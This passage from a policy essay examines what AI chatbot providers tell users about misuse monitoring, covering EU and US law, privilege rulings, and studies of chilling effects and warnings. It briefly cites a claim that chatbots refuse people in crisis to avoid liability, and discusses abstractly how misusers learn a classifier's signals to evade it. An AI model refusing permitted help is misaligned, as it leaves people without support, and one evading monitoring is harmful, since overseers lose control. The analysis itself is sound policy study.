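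The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, read Article 22 broadly in draft guidelines of September 2025. *The EU Digital Services Act through a GDPR lens*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, explains that under the guidelines, online services that handle reports of illegal content automatically would have to meet Article 22's safeguards and tell users about the automated tools. Meta objected in its response that the board was misapplying the article to routine platform operations. Meta has an obvious interest in a narrower reading, but its objection has some force, because if every automatic block counted as a significant decision, providers would have to offer human review to every spammer they blocked.

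Even a provider with a good reason to hide a flag from a suspect who asks about it needs a statute that allows it to, or a convincing argument that disclosure would harm someone else's rights. Article 23 allows exceptions for preventing and investigating crime, but only where EU or national law creates them and they are necessary and proportionate.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, deals more directly with moderation. Its duties depend on the type of service. Articles 14 and 15 apply to all intermediaries. Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store user-provided information at the user's request. Article 20 and much of Article 24 apply only to online platforms, which are hosting services, such as social networks, that also make users' information available to the public.

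Article 14, in the final text published by the Council of the European Union, requires providers to describe in their terms the restrictions they impose and the tools they use for moderation, "including algorithmic decision-making, and human review". The terms must be in plain language, and providers must tell users about significant changes. OpenAI's moderation page covers much of this, but the duty applies to the terms themselves, so the help articles that hold most of the detail may not count. Article 14 makes no exception for information that might help people misuse a service, but one is probably unnecessary because a provider can describe its tools without publishing thresholds.

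Articles 15 and 24 require regular public reports on moderation. The reports must include indicators of how accurate the automated tools are and how often they may be wrong.

Article 17 creates the strongest right to individual notice. A hosting service that suspends an account, or ends all or part of its service to someone, because of what she provided must give her a clear and specific statement of reasons. It has to reach her by the date the restriction starts, if the service has her contact details. The statement must cover:

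- the facts behind the decision, and whether it followed a report or the provider's own investigation;
- whether software detected the content or took part in the decision;
- the law or the term that she broke, and why the provider thinks so;
- how to contest the decision.

Where Article 17 applies, providers must notify users, although OpenAI's "may notify" wording suggests that notice is optional. The article exempts bulk commercial spam and removals ordered by an authority, but not accounts under police investigation. A provider could still withhold some details, because its reasons need only be as precise as is reasonably possible in the circumstances. For example, it could tell a user that she had sought help with an attack without identifying the message that revealed this.

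Article 17 requires a provider to give a user a statement of reasons only when it imposes a restriction. If a reviewer reads a flagged chat and finds no misuse, the user gets no statement. The provider also doesn't have to send one if it reports a user to the police but leaves her account open.

Article 20 gives users of online platforms a free complaints system. Platforms can't leave decisions on these complaints to software alone, and qualified staff must supervise them. If a complaint fails, the user can take it to a certified outside body at little or no cost, though that body's decision isn't binding.

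### Which parts of a chatbot does the Act cover?

Legislators wrote the DSA with websites and social networks in mind, so it is not obvious how it applies to private conversations with a chatbot. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, examine ChatGPT feature by feature. They accept that its answers don't count as hosted content, because OpenAI's model writes them. But users provide the prompts, and implicitly ask OpenAI to store them because they expect to return to old conversations. On this view, private chats make ChatGPT a hosting service but not an online platform, because the public can't see them. Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users build and can list in a public catalogue, meet the definition of a platform.

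| Part of ChatGPT | Likely type of service | Terms describe moderation (Art. 14) | Reasons for a penalty (Art. 17) | Complaints system (Art. 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public custom GPTs | Online platform | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private chats | Hosting service, disputed | Yes, if hosting | Yes, if hosting | No |
| Web search | Search engine | Yes | Unclear | No |

The weak point is the claim that users implicitly request storage. Lorente and Gardhouse quote an earlier paper by Hacker and colleagues, who argue that users of such models ask for information and hardly provide it. That seems right for a question such as "how long do I boil an egg?" but wrong for an uploaded manuscript. The argument from old conversations also doesn't work for temporary chats, since users don't expect to return to them. The case for applying Article 17 may therefore be weakest for the chats that OpenAI stores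 mainly for monitoring.

In practice OpenAI doesn't insist on a narrow reading of the Digital Services Act. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ordinary ChatGPT as well as search, custom GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora. It says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20 but doesn't specify which. It also counts warnings as a type of service suspension. If a warning is a suspension, Article 17 would require OpenAI to give users reasons for warnings as well as bans.

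A banned user could also argue that OpenAI has suspended her from an online platform and therefore owes her the Article 20 procedure. A single account gives access to every part of ChatGPT, so a ban for something she typed in a private chat also shuts her out of the public catalogue.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first time an AI chatbot had received that designation (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives 185.6 million for ChatGPT search in the six months to September. The designation brings additional duties from January 2027. The most useful for informing users are the duties to provide a short, clear summary of the terms, including how to contest a decision,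 and to publish the terms in every official language of the countries OpenAI serves.

It isn't settled how far ChatGPT's DSA designation applies to ordinary chats. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and doesn't appear to have separated its functions. They think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If so, auditors and regulators could examine misuse monitoring, but that alone wouldn't give users any new notice.

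### Scanning for child abuse material

The EU has one rule that specifically requires companies to explain monitoring. Its ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of messages, but since 2021 a temporary regulation has made an exception that lets companies voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse material. Companies that do this must tell users clearly and prominently that they rely on the exception, how the scanning works in general, and how it affects confidentiality, including that they may pass data to the police. If they remove content or block an account, they must tell the user how to seek redress. A provider could follow these requirements almost line by line in a general notice about misuse monitoring.

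The European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) reports that the exception expired on 3 April this year, after members rejected an extension in March by 311 votes to 228. The Council adopted a renewal on 24 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council adopted Regulation extending the ePrivacy derogation for child sexual abuse detection*. The reinstated exception runs until 2028 while negotiations on a permanent law continue.

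The EU's interim ePrivacy derogation, which let providers voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), probably didn't cover conversations with a chatbot. Digital Watch's *EU interim ePrivacy derogation for voluntary CSAM detection expires* lists messaging, webmail and internet telephony among the services it covered, all of which carry messages between people. OpenAI still scans uploads. In its DSA disclosures for 2024, it says that it checks every image and video uploaded to its consumer services, that a human moderator reviews possible matches, and that it reports illegal material to the US clearing house for such cases. The GDPR and the DSA govern what OpenAI must tell EU users about this, and neither requires a prominent warning that material may reach the police.

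### Consumer protection in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. The main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. Promising users that "nobody reads your chats" while staff review flagged ones would be deceptive under this test.

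In 2023, the FTC alleged that Ring, Amazon's maker of doorbell cameras, had let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos, and that for years it hadn't adequately told customers about human review or obtained their consent. Ring's terms mentioned using recordings to improve its products, but the FTC complained that Ring had buried this information. Ring settled for $5.8 million, so no court ruled on the argument. But the case suggests that a sentence deep in a privacy policy may not protect a company whose staff look at material that customers assume is private.

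Section 5 has much less effect on a provider that says little about monitoring. It doesn't require a company to publish a monitoring notice, and leaving out details such as how long it keeps classifier scores is deceptive only if the omission misleads people.

State law fills some of the gap. California's privacy law has a rule similar to Article 13 that requires larger companies to state, when they collect personal information, what kinds they collect, why, and how long they keep each kind or how they decide that. The state's new regulations on automated decisions require companies, from January 2027, to give people notice and an explanation when software makes decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit or health care, but the list of covered decisions doesn't include closing a chatbot account.

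The best-known state AI laws of 2025 cover related subjects, not misuse monitoring itself. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to publish how they respond to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report yearly how often they refer users to crisis services. Users can learn from the published protocol that software looks for signs of suicidal thoughts, but the law doesn't require operators to say whether staff read the chats.

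California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They may redact passages to protect trade secrets or public safety if they describe what kind of information they removed and why. Legislators could use the same approach for misuse monitoring, so that users would at least know what kind of information a provider was withholding.

### When a privacy policy counts against the user

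A notice about monitoring can also become evidence of what the user expected. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) reports that The Washington Post found chats cited in 12 public court cases over two years, and that the true number is probably higher. In one case, a teenager sued social media companies over addiction, and defence lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, which included a question about what his father had meant by a remark on the settlement.

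Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he received a grand jury subpoena, he used Claude, without instruction from his lawyers, to write reports setting out possible defences. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges when it searched his home. Heppner claimed attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice.

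Judge Jed Rakoff rejected the claim in *United States v. Heppner* (2026). He found that the exchanges weren't confidential, partly because Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, trained on them, and might disclose them to third parties including "governmental regulatory authorities". He also cited a January 2026 order in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, which held that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations that they voluntarily disclose to a chatbot and that the company keeps in the normal course of business.

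Heppner would have lost even under the most protective policy. Rakoff wrote that the privilege claim failed simply because Claude isn't a lawyer. He also rejected Heppner's claim to a related protection for material prepared for litigation, because Heppner's lawyers hadn't asked for the reports, and the policy played no part in that ruling. The policy's wording could do more harm when users enter information from their lawyers, as Heppner had. Rakoff held in a footnote that Heppner gave up any privilege in that information by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, and added that the policy left him no reasonable expectation that it would stay confidential.

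Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and ask what would happen to a defendant who needed an AI translator to talk to his lawyer. This is a serious objection, although Rakoff suggested that the answer might be different if a lawyer had directed the client to use the tool. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that the ruling also left open how another provider's policy or a non-public tool would affect the analysis. It contrasts the case with a Michigan ruling in which the court protected the material of a litigant who had no lawyer and used ChatGPT.

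If those open questions are resolved as the wording suggests, a company with a zero data retention (ZDR) contract could have a stronger claim to confidentiality than a person with a free account. The people most likely to ask a chatbot for legal help because they can't afford a lawyer would then have the weakest protection.

Privilege is separate from the Fourth Amendment, which generally requires the government to get a warrant for searches where people have a reasonable expectation of privacy. The Fourth Amendment wasn't in dispute in Heppner's case, because the FBI had a warrant, but it would matter if the police obtained chats from a provider without one. The Supreme Court held in the 1970s that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in records they hand to a bank or in the numbers they dial. In 2018 it declined to extend that rule to long-term phone location records.

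The leading case on email is *United States v. Warshak* (2010). A federal appeals court held that police need a warrant to get emails from an internet provider, even though the provider in that case had reserved a right to access them. But the court suggested that the result might be different if a provider stated an intention to "audit, inspect, and monitor" its customers' emails, and AI providers now say almost exactly that about chats.

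Orin Kerr, a law professor, argues in *Terms of Service and Fourth Amendment Rights* (2024) that such terms should have little or no effect on Fourth Amendment rights. He reasons that a contract governs what the user and the company owe each other, while the Fourth Amendment protects the user against the government, which isn't a party to the contract. The Supreme Court held in 1964 that a hotel clerk couldn't consent to a police search of a guest's room, even though guests accept that cleaners will enter. Kerr acknowledges that many courts have recently ruled the other way. However, the federal appeals court for New York moved towards his position in *United States v. Maher* (2024), holding that Google's warning that it "may" review content didn't remove a user's expectation of privacy against the government.

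Kerr's argument is persuasive for email, where the company carries a message to someone else. It is harder to apply to chatbots, because the user is writing to the provider's own product, and a court could compare this to giving information to a bank. The January order in the OpenAI litigation already treats chats as voluntarily disclosed to the company. But many people use chatbots to draft letters and think through private problems, which is more like writing in a notebook than giving information to a bank.

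Until courts settle this, a policy's wording may weaken users' claims to privacy or privilege in court, and providers have little reason to prevent that. A provider risks a deception claim if it reserves too few rights, but in the United States it risks almost nothing by reserving every right it might want, because the user bears any loss of privacy or privilege. Broad wording also tells users less. "We may disclose your data to government authorities" covers everything from a court order to a routine favour, whereas a promise to contact the police only over an imminent threat to life would give users a clearer warning and a better argument in court.

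## How do people respond to being told they are monitored?

A court may treat a privacy policy as evidence of what a user expected, but few users read these policies, and many are wrong about who can see their chats. Correcting these mistakes might deter misuse, but it might also stop people who intend no misuse from asking certain questions. Researchers have studied both effects, mostly on search engines, Wikipedia, Reddit and hacked computers, so it is unclear how far the results apply to private conversations with a chatbot.

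### What users believe

The most direct figures come from DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 US adults in June 2026, which asked whether people knew six facts about how chatbot companies store, review and disclose conversations. It found that 43 per cent knew none of them, as did a third of self-described active AI users. One of the six facts was that employees can read conversations, so at most 57 per cent knew this. Only 25 per cent knew that courts and the police can subpoena chats.

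DuckDuckGo offers a rival chatbot that it promotes as private, so it benefits from alarming results. Its list also didn't mention that a provider might report a user to the police on its own initiative, which even someone who knows about subpoenas may not expect.

Privacy policies do little to fill these gaps. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, in *From Awareness to Practice*, surveyed 267 US chatbot users and found that they seldom read the policies and knew little about them. The sample was recruited through social media, friends and colleagues, so it isn't representative, but if anything it probably overstates what the public knows.

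Interviews give a better idea of what people believe instead. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. Thirteen never read privacy policies, and 17 had only a vague idea of what happened to their data. Seven thought HIPAA, the US law on the confidentiality of health records, protected their chats, which it generally doesn't. One remembered signing confidentiality papers with her therapists and assumed ChatGPT's terms contained something similar. Another woman, however, thought the company probably sold whatever she wrote about her mental health, and a man said he couldn't stop the data collection anyway.

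The same notice would affect people differently depending on what they already believe about their privacy. Someone who believes her chats are as confidential as therapy would be alarmed to learn that staff may read flagged ones. Someone who assumes that the company sells everything might find the notice reassuring, especially if it set limits on the monitoring.

People confide in chatbots despite distrusting them. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, and 82 per cent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. On average, respondents doubted that their own conversations would stay private, yet 47 per cent had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35 per cent had discussed their finances.

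Tran and colleagues also ran an experiment in which each participant rated 30 short scenarios where someone received the participant's ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied seven details, including the recipient (such as a hospital or a government agency), the purpose (such as advertising or fighting terrorism) and whether the participant had consented. Participants found the sharing more acceptable if they had consented, if the chats were anonymous, or if the chats had been stripped of personal details. The recipient and the purpose made no detectable difference.

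This is surprising, because contextual integrity predicts that people will care a great deal about who receives information and why. Participants may have objected to any sharing. Either way, the result is a problem for misuse monitoring, because providers can't offer the safeguards that people valued. Reviewers can't work with anonymous chats, and if users could refuse monitoring, the people it is meant to catch would refuse.

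Providers can at least tell users who reads their chats. About half of the participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) wanted to know who could access their conversations. One participant also wanted someone independent to verify that companies deleted chats when they promised to.

### The reaction of August 2025

In August 2025, OpenAI said partway through a long blog post about ChatGPT and mental health crises that a small team reviewed the conversations of users who were planning to harm others, and might refer cases to the police if there was an imminent threat of serious physical harm. *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, Al-Sibai's article for the technology site Futurism, collected the responses.

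The novelist John Darnielle mocked the idea that involving the police would help, and others argued that armed officers often make a mental health crisis worse. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, worried about criminal defence lawyers, who often write about crimes as part of their work. Al-Sibai asked how OpenAI would deal with hoaxers who impersonated someone and typed threats to get that person raided. She also pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called for chats to be as private as conversations with a therapist, lawyer or doctor.

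The AI developer Charles McGuinness went further and suggested that OpenAI might already be passing "interesting" content to the US government. He cited Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked documents in 2013 about mass surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA). OpenAI had not announced any such practice, but it had also given readers little information they could use to check his suspicion, such as the number of referrals.

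Some people blamed OpenAI for the policy, but Ari Cohn, a lawyer at a free speech group, called it a predictable result of lawsuits and press campaigns that held the company responsible for what unwell people did.

The angry posts a journalist chose suggest that OpenAI announced police referral poorly, but they don't show what most users thought, or that people stopped using ChatGPT or changed what they typed. OpenAI disclosed the practice in a passage of a post on another subject, and some users learned of it only through headlines that left out its limits. OpenAI said at the time that it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, a detail that would have mattered to many of the people most worried by the news.

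### Do people hold back when they learn they are watched?

Snowden's leaks in June 2013 let researchers study what people do as well as what they say. The NSA had already been collecting data for years, so the leaks changed only what the public knew. If people suddenly behaved differently that month, they were reacting to the news, not to the monitoring.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and nuclear enrichment, from January 2012 to August 2014. He took the subjects from a list of terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. After June 2013, average monthly views fell 19 per cent, from about 2.8 million to 2.2 million.

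Averages can mislead if traffic was already changing, so Penney also used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend line to the months before an event and another to the months after it, then measures the gap between them. The gap was over 30 per cent of the May 2013 views. When he left out the article on Hamas, whose readership rose sharply during two wars in Gaza, the gap was just under 25 per cent, and the trend changed from rising to falling. But overall views of English Wikipedia also dropped by about 15 per cent in June 2013. Subtracting that drop leaves roughly ten percentage points that the leaks might explain.

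The study became evidence when the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA, and the US Justice Department hired a statistician to rebut it. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, Salzberg (2019) noted that 35 of the 48 articles had their busiest month before May 2013 and concluded that the leaks couldn't have caused their declines. That conclusion is too strong, since an article can peak in January and still lose readers in June because of the news. He also objected that half of the monthly totals lay outside the model's 95 per cent confidence interval. That isn't a serious fault if the interval shows uncertainty about the trend line, because individual months can then often fall outside it.

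Two of Salzberg's other objections are stronger. Penney's model assumes a single break in June 2013, so it can mistake a decline that began earlier for an effect of the leaks. And the four most-read articles were about Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan, whose readership probably depends more on the news than on fear of surveillance. Salzberg also found no long-term decline when he extended the data to 2018, with a ten-month gap. Some immediate drop in June 2013 still seems likely, but the evidence for a permanent one is poor.

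Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller effect on Google searches. Their working paper, whose abstract appears on The Living Library, covered searches in eleven countries for 282 terms that independent raters had scored for sensitivity. In Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker reports that US searches for terms that might get someone into trouble with the government fell by about 5 per cent. People in ten of America's main trading partners also searched less for personally sensitive terms such as "eating disorder".

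The foreign result may matter more for chatbots than the American one. News about counter-terrorism seems to have deterred some people from looking up illnesses. If so, a notice that mentions only violence could still discourage someone from asking about depression.

Many people who believe they are watched carry on as before. Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* cites a 2007 survey of Muslim Americans in which 70.7 per cent believed that the government monitored Muslims' internet use, but 89.1 per cent hadn't changed their own internet use. Penney asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid his 48 topics if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly on the unlikely side.

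It is hard to say whether notice from an AI provider would have a larger effect. It might, because a chatbot user usually has an account in her own name and may write at length about her life, while a Wikipedia reader only opens a page. But a provider can close her account but can't prosecute her, and she may value the chatbot too much to leave.

A user can also keep using the chatbot but change what she tells it, which page counts would miss. Ten of Kwesi's 21 participants withheld or disguised details about themselves. One of them, a woman over 65, asked the chatbot to treat her as a character in a book. In *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026), a study of people who share a chatbot account, participants softened or deleted sensitive questions because the others might see them. Several participants in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into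 Conversational Agents* (2026) said they had become more careful after using a privacy panel beside the chat, which isn't surprising because the researchers had asked them to remove personal data. These studies suggest that people edit themselves, but none of them tested the effect of a notice about misuse monitoring.

This kind of editing could make monitoring less accurate, because reviewers rely on context. If the novelist from the courthouse example cut her plot and characters after learning that staff might read her chats, she would remove the details most likely to clear her. A reviewer might make the opposite mistake with the woman who presented herself as a character in a book, and take her real distress for fiction.

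### Do warnings deter people who mean harm?

The closest experimental test of a monitoring notice involved hackers. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) set up computers for intruders to break into, 86 in a first experiment and 502 in a second. Once an intruder got in, some of the computers displayed a warning that the owner monitored and recorded use of the system and might give evidence of crime to the police. This is similar to what AI providers tell their users.

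The researchers recorded what happened on every machine, so the only difference was whether the intruder had been warned. Over more than 4,700 break-ins, the warning shortened intruders' visits but didn't make them leave at once or reduce the number of break-ins. A shorter visit may mean less damage, although some intruders may just have worked faster. Automated attacks could also have diluted the effect, since a warning doesn't deter a script.

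A threat to identify chatbot users is more credible than a threat to identify these intruders, because many users have given the provider a phone number or a payment card. Almost all chatbot users are also doing nothing wrong, whereas everyone who saw the banner had already broken in, so the experiment did not test how a warning affects honest people.

Warnings about child sexual abuse material have a similar limitation, because they appear when someone searches for something plainly illegal. Google and Microsoft began blocking such searches and showing warnings in 2013. Steel (2015), in *Web-Based Child Pornography*, estimated that searches for the material then fell by 67 per cent in a year, with no comparable fall on the Russian search engine Yandex, which hadn't taken similar steps. This is good evidence that the measures worked on those search engines, but the companies introduced warnings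 and blocking together, so the fall can't be credited to the warnings alone. Some people may also have searched elsewhere.

A later project on Pornhub's UK site combined warnings with an offer of help. Anyone who searched for terms linked to child abuse saw a warning and a simple chatbot that offered contact with Stop It Now, a confidential helpline. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) found that such searches fell over the study period and that most sessions with a warning triggered only one. The chatbot appeared more than two million times, but only 1,656 people asked it for more information, and about 68 contacted the helpline. The study had no control group, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that warnings are far better at interrupting a search than at persuading someone to get help.

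An AI provider that copied these warnings would mostly show them to innocent people. Few innocent people type the search terms that triggered Pornhub's message, but a classifier for planned violence will also flag novelists, journalists and frightened relatives.

### Do people follow rules better once they know them?

Some people break rules because they don't know them, and telling them helps. Matias (2019), in *Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation Through Social Norms*, ran an experiment in Reddit's science forum, which had 13 million subscribers. He randomly chose which of 2,190 discussions would display the forum's rules at the top. Displaying the rules raised newcomers' likelihood of complying by more than eight percentage points and increased the number of newcomers taking part by 70 per cent on average.

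The notice about enforcement increased participation, which is relevant to chilling effects. Matias attributes the increase to the rules reassuring people who feared harassment by others. That reason doesn't apply to a private chat, where nobody else is present. A novelist might still be glad to learn that a provider allows violent fiction, and write more freely as a result.

Explaining a moderation decision afterwards seems to help too. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* When moderators removed a post and explained why, the author was less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from automated accounts worked about as well as those from people, which is encouraging for AI providers that couldn't write to every user by hand. But moderators chose which users received explanations and may have favoured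 those who seemed willing to learn, so the study may overstate the effect.

In a related study, *Did You Suspect the Post Would Be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users whose posts moderators had removed. More than a third didn't understand why, and only 18 per cent agreed the removal was appropriate. Those who had read the rules or received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair and to say they would post again.

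These results apply best to ordinary rule-breakers, such as a student who doesn't realise that a provider bans some requests. They don't apply well to fraudsters, who usually know the rules. Reddit's moderators also judge public posts, whereas conversations with an AI are private. A person who learns that a provider objected to something in her conversation also learns that software or staff examined it, and she may mind that more than the penalty.

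### Would clear notice drive away people who need help?

Telling users about monitoring could do the most damage in conversations about mental health. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein et al., 2026) surveyed 202 US adults who had recent mental health problems and had used a chatbot for support. Half had thought about suicide or wished they were dead in the past year. The most common reason for turning to AI, chosen by 62.4 per cent, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. Some 21.3 per cent were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant feared being admitted to hospital, with nobody left to look after a husband with Alzheimer's.

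For people like this, a notice that staff may read chats and contact the authorities could bring back the fear that led them to a chatbot. AI was the only support for 16.3 per cent of participants (about 33 people), 70 per cent of whom had had suicidal thoughts in the past year.

Yet the same participants wanted openness. When they rated the importance of seven qualities in a chatbot's responses, transparency about the limits of privacy averaged 4.34 out of 5, second only to honesty about uncertainty. Warmth came last. These ratings don't show whether people would keep talking after learning what the limits were.

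Opinions differed more about what a chatbot should do if someone tells it they are thinking of killing themselves. Participants ranked six possible responses. Connecting the person to a human immediately was the first choice of 21.8 per cent and the last choice of 24.8 per cent. Varadarajan and colleagues also scored how strongly each participant preferred crisis resources or a handover over continued conversation. This preference was weakest among those most likely to need intervention. People without recent suicidal thoughts averaged +1.30, people with such thoughts +0.54, and people with at least two signs of risk +0.07, which is almost no preference.

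The researchers asked about a hypothetical conversation, and a handover to a crisis worker is very different from a visit by the police. They also surveyed only people who already used chatbots, so the sample can't include anyone a notice had driven away. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) has the same gap, because its 53 written accounts came from people who had used AI in a crisis. These respondents had also turned to AI because they couldn't get professional help or feared burdening others.

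In a randomised experiment, Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997) played 562 California teenagers a recording of a visit to a doctor. Some heard the doctor promise complete confidentiality, some heard a promise with exceptions, and the rest heard nothing about confidentiality. The promises raised the share willing to discuss sensitive subjects from 39 to 46.5 per cent, and the share willing to come back from 53 to 67 per cent. More teenagers were willing to return after the unconditional promise than after the one with exceptions.

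AI providers can't honestly make the unconditional promise. The trial suggests that explaining the exceptions may still be better than saying nothing, at least if the explanation includes a real promise about everything else. "We may review your conversations" contains no such promise. The result also doesn't transfer exactly to chatbots, because some users, like the seven in Kwesi's interviews, already assume the law protects them. They would learn from an accurate notice that they don't have this protection, and some would probably say less.

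Users who mistakenly believe their conversations are secret should be corrected, even though the belief helps them to talk, because they are relying on a secrecy that doesn't exist. Chatbots can make this worse by promising confidentiality. Some of Varadarajan's participants had used chatbots that did so, and those who met such promises more often also tended to rely more heavily on AI. A user who has received that promise in a chat is unlikely to look for a correction in a help article.

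The timing of the notice matters too. Nine of Kwesi's 21 participants wanted chatbots to recognise conversations about mental health and offer privacy prompts or temporary chats. One said that someone in crisis "isn't going to stop and think to enable a VPN", a tool that hides a user's location, and she wanted the chatbot to offer such protection unprompted. A warning about human review at that moment might instead lead the person to close the window. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026), several of whose authors worked for Microsoft, argues that chatbots miss a chance to help when, to avoid liability, they refuse to engage with people in crisis. A legalistic privacy warning during such a conversation could feel much like a refusal.

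Clear notice before a crisis therefore looks safer than a warning during one, but nobody seems to have tested this with chatbot users. Providers could test it fairly easily by randomly showing new users different wordings of the notice and comparing how many later raise a health problem, mention suicidal thoughts or stop using the service.

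## What does disclosure give away to people who misuse the service?

The usual reason for telling users little about monitoring is that people who misuse the service will read the same notice and use it to avoid detection. If they do, the provider's openness harms other people, such as the victims of a fraud that the provider would otherwise have stopped. The argument is strong for some kinds of information and weak for others, and a provider can use it as an excuse for saying little.

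### The case for secrecy

Police and tax authorities argued long before AI providers did that disclosing their methods would help people evade them. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, collect several versions of this argument before criticising them. The legal scholar William Stuntz called law enforcement "a game of cat and mouse" that the government easily wins because most criminals aren't very bright. He thought terrorists were different, because the most dangerous ones would use anything they learned from a public debate about tactics. An FBI official said in an affidavit that discussing phone-tracking equipment in court could help suspects develop countermeasures. The US tax authority, the IRS, keeps secret the formula that helps it choose which tax returns to audit and the score it gives each return.

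Disclosure can also reassure people whose misuse the monitoring doesn't cover. The law professor Bernard Harcourt argues that if the IRS announced which groups it audited, everyone else would know they could cheat more safely. An AI provider that published a complete list of what its classifiers detect would have the same problem, because the list would also show what they miss.

The case for secrecy is in some ways stronger for chatbots than for tax. A taxpayer may have to change how he runs his business to look honest, but a chatbot user only has to change his words. Software also treats the same input the same way every time. Cofone and Strandburg point out that a human interviewer may notice when applicants start to exploit a rule, while an algorithm will go on applying it until somebody changes it. Someone who wants help with a weapon may also need only one successful conversation, whereas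 a fraudster needs many.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security engineers have long distrusted systems that depend on secrecy about how they work. In the nineteenth century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should be secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The mathematician Claude Shannon later expressed the same idea as "the enemy knows the system". Designs are hard to keep secret because many people build and use them. A key is short and easy to replace, so if it leaks, the owner can change it and keep the cipher.

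Misuse monitoring can follow this principle up to a point. A provider can say that software scans messages, that staff read some of them and that it looks for links between accounts, while keeping its current signals and thresholds secret. Those signals and thresholds serve as the key, and the provider can change them when it retrains a classifier. In its August preview of Private Safety Processing, OpenAI explained where customers' content would be stored, who would hold the encryption keys and what its staff would see after an alert, but not which patterns would set off an alert.

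Disclosure can weaken misuse detection in a way that it doesn't weaken a good cipher, because detection is statistical. Someone who knows how a good cipher works still can't read the message without the key, and a wrong guess at the key doesn't tell him how close he was. A classifier looks for features that often accompany misuse, and someone who knows those features may be able to avoid them and continue the misuse. A better design can't remove this problem entirely, because an author and a poisoner may type the same question. Visible reactions, such as refusals and bans, can also help misusers learn what the provider detects.

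A provider has reason to keep some details of its monitoring secret, but it shouldn't rely on them staying secret. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations that the company shut down, says that "security through obscurity" is no longer viable for internet-connected systems, because AI helps attackers make sense of unusual configurations. Anthropic was writing about companies that hackers attack, but the point probably applies to its own hidden detection rules too.

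### When does knowing the signals help?

*The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) defines gaming as changing a proxy without changing what it is meant to measure. Algorithms that judge people rely on proxies because they usually can't observe what they are meant to measure. For example, an insurer might estimate a customer's health from a fitness tracker. A customer who straps the tracker to his dog is gaming the algorithm, but one who starts exercising to improve his score isn't, because he really is healthier. Similarly, a chatbot user who reads the rules and drops a plan to harass someone isn't gaming the monitoring, but one who disguises the plan is.

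One example from policing is a set of American guidelines for spotting drug couriers on motorways. Officers looked for signs such as a single key on the keyring, fast-food bags and an air freshener. Once a drug ring learns the list, it can tell its drivers to tidy their cars. The police can respond by adding signs, changing them often, or relying on things that couriers can't easily change, such as the smell of the drugs. They can't easily keep their reasons secret, because US constitutional law requires them to justify most stops and searches. AI providers have much more freedom to keep their reasons secret, at least in the United States.

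Bambauer and Zarsky weigh gaming and the responses to it against four values (autonomy, accuracy, fairness and efficiency), which they decline to rank. They don't say that secrecy is always justified. It may protect accuracy, for example, but it gives people less control over how an algorithm judges them.

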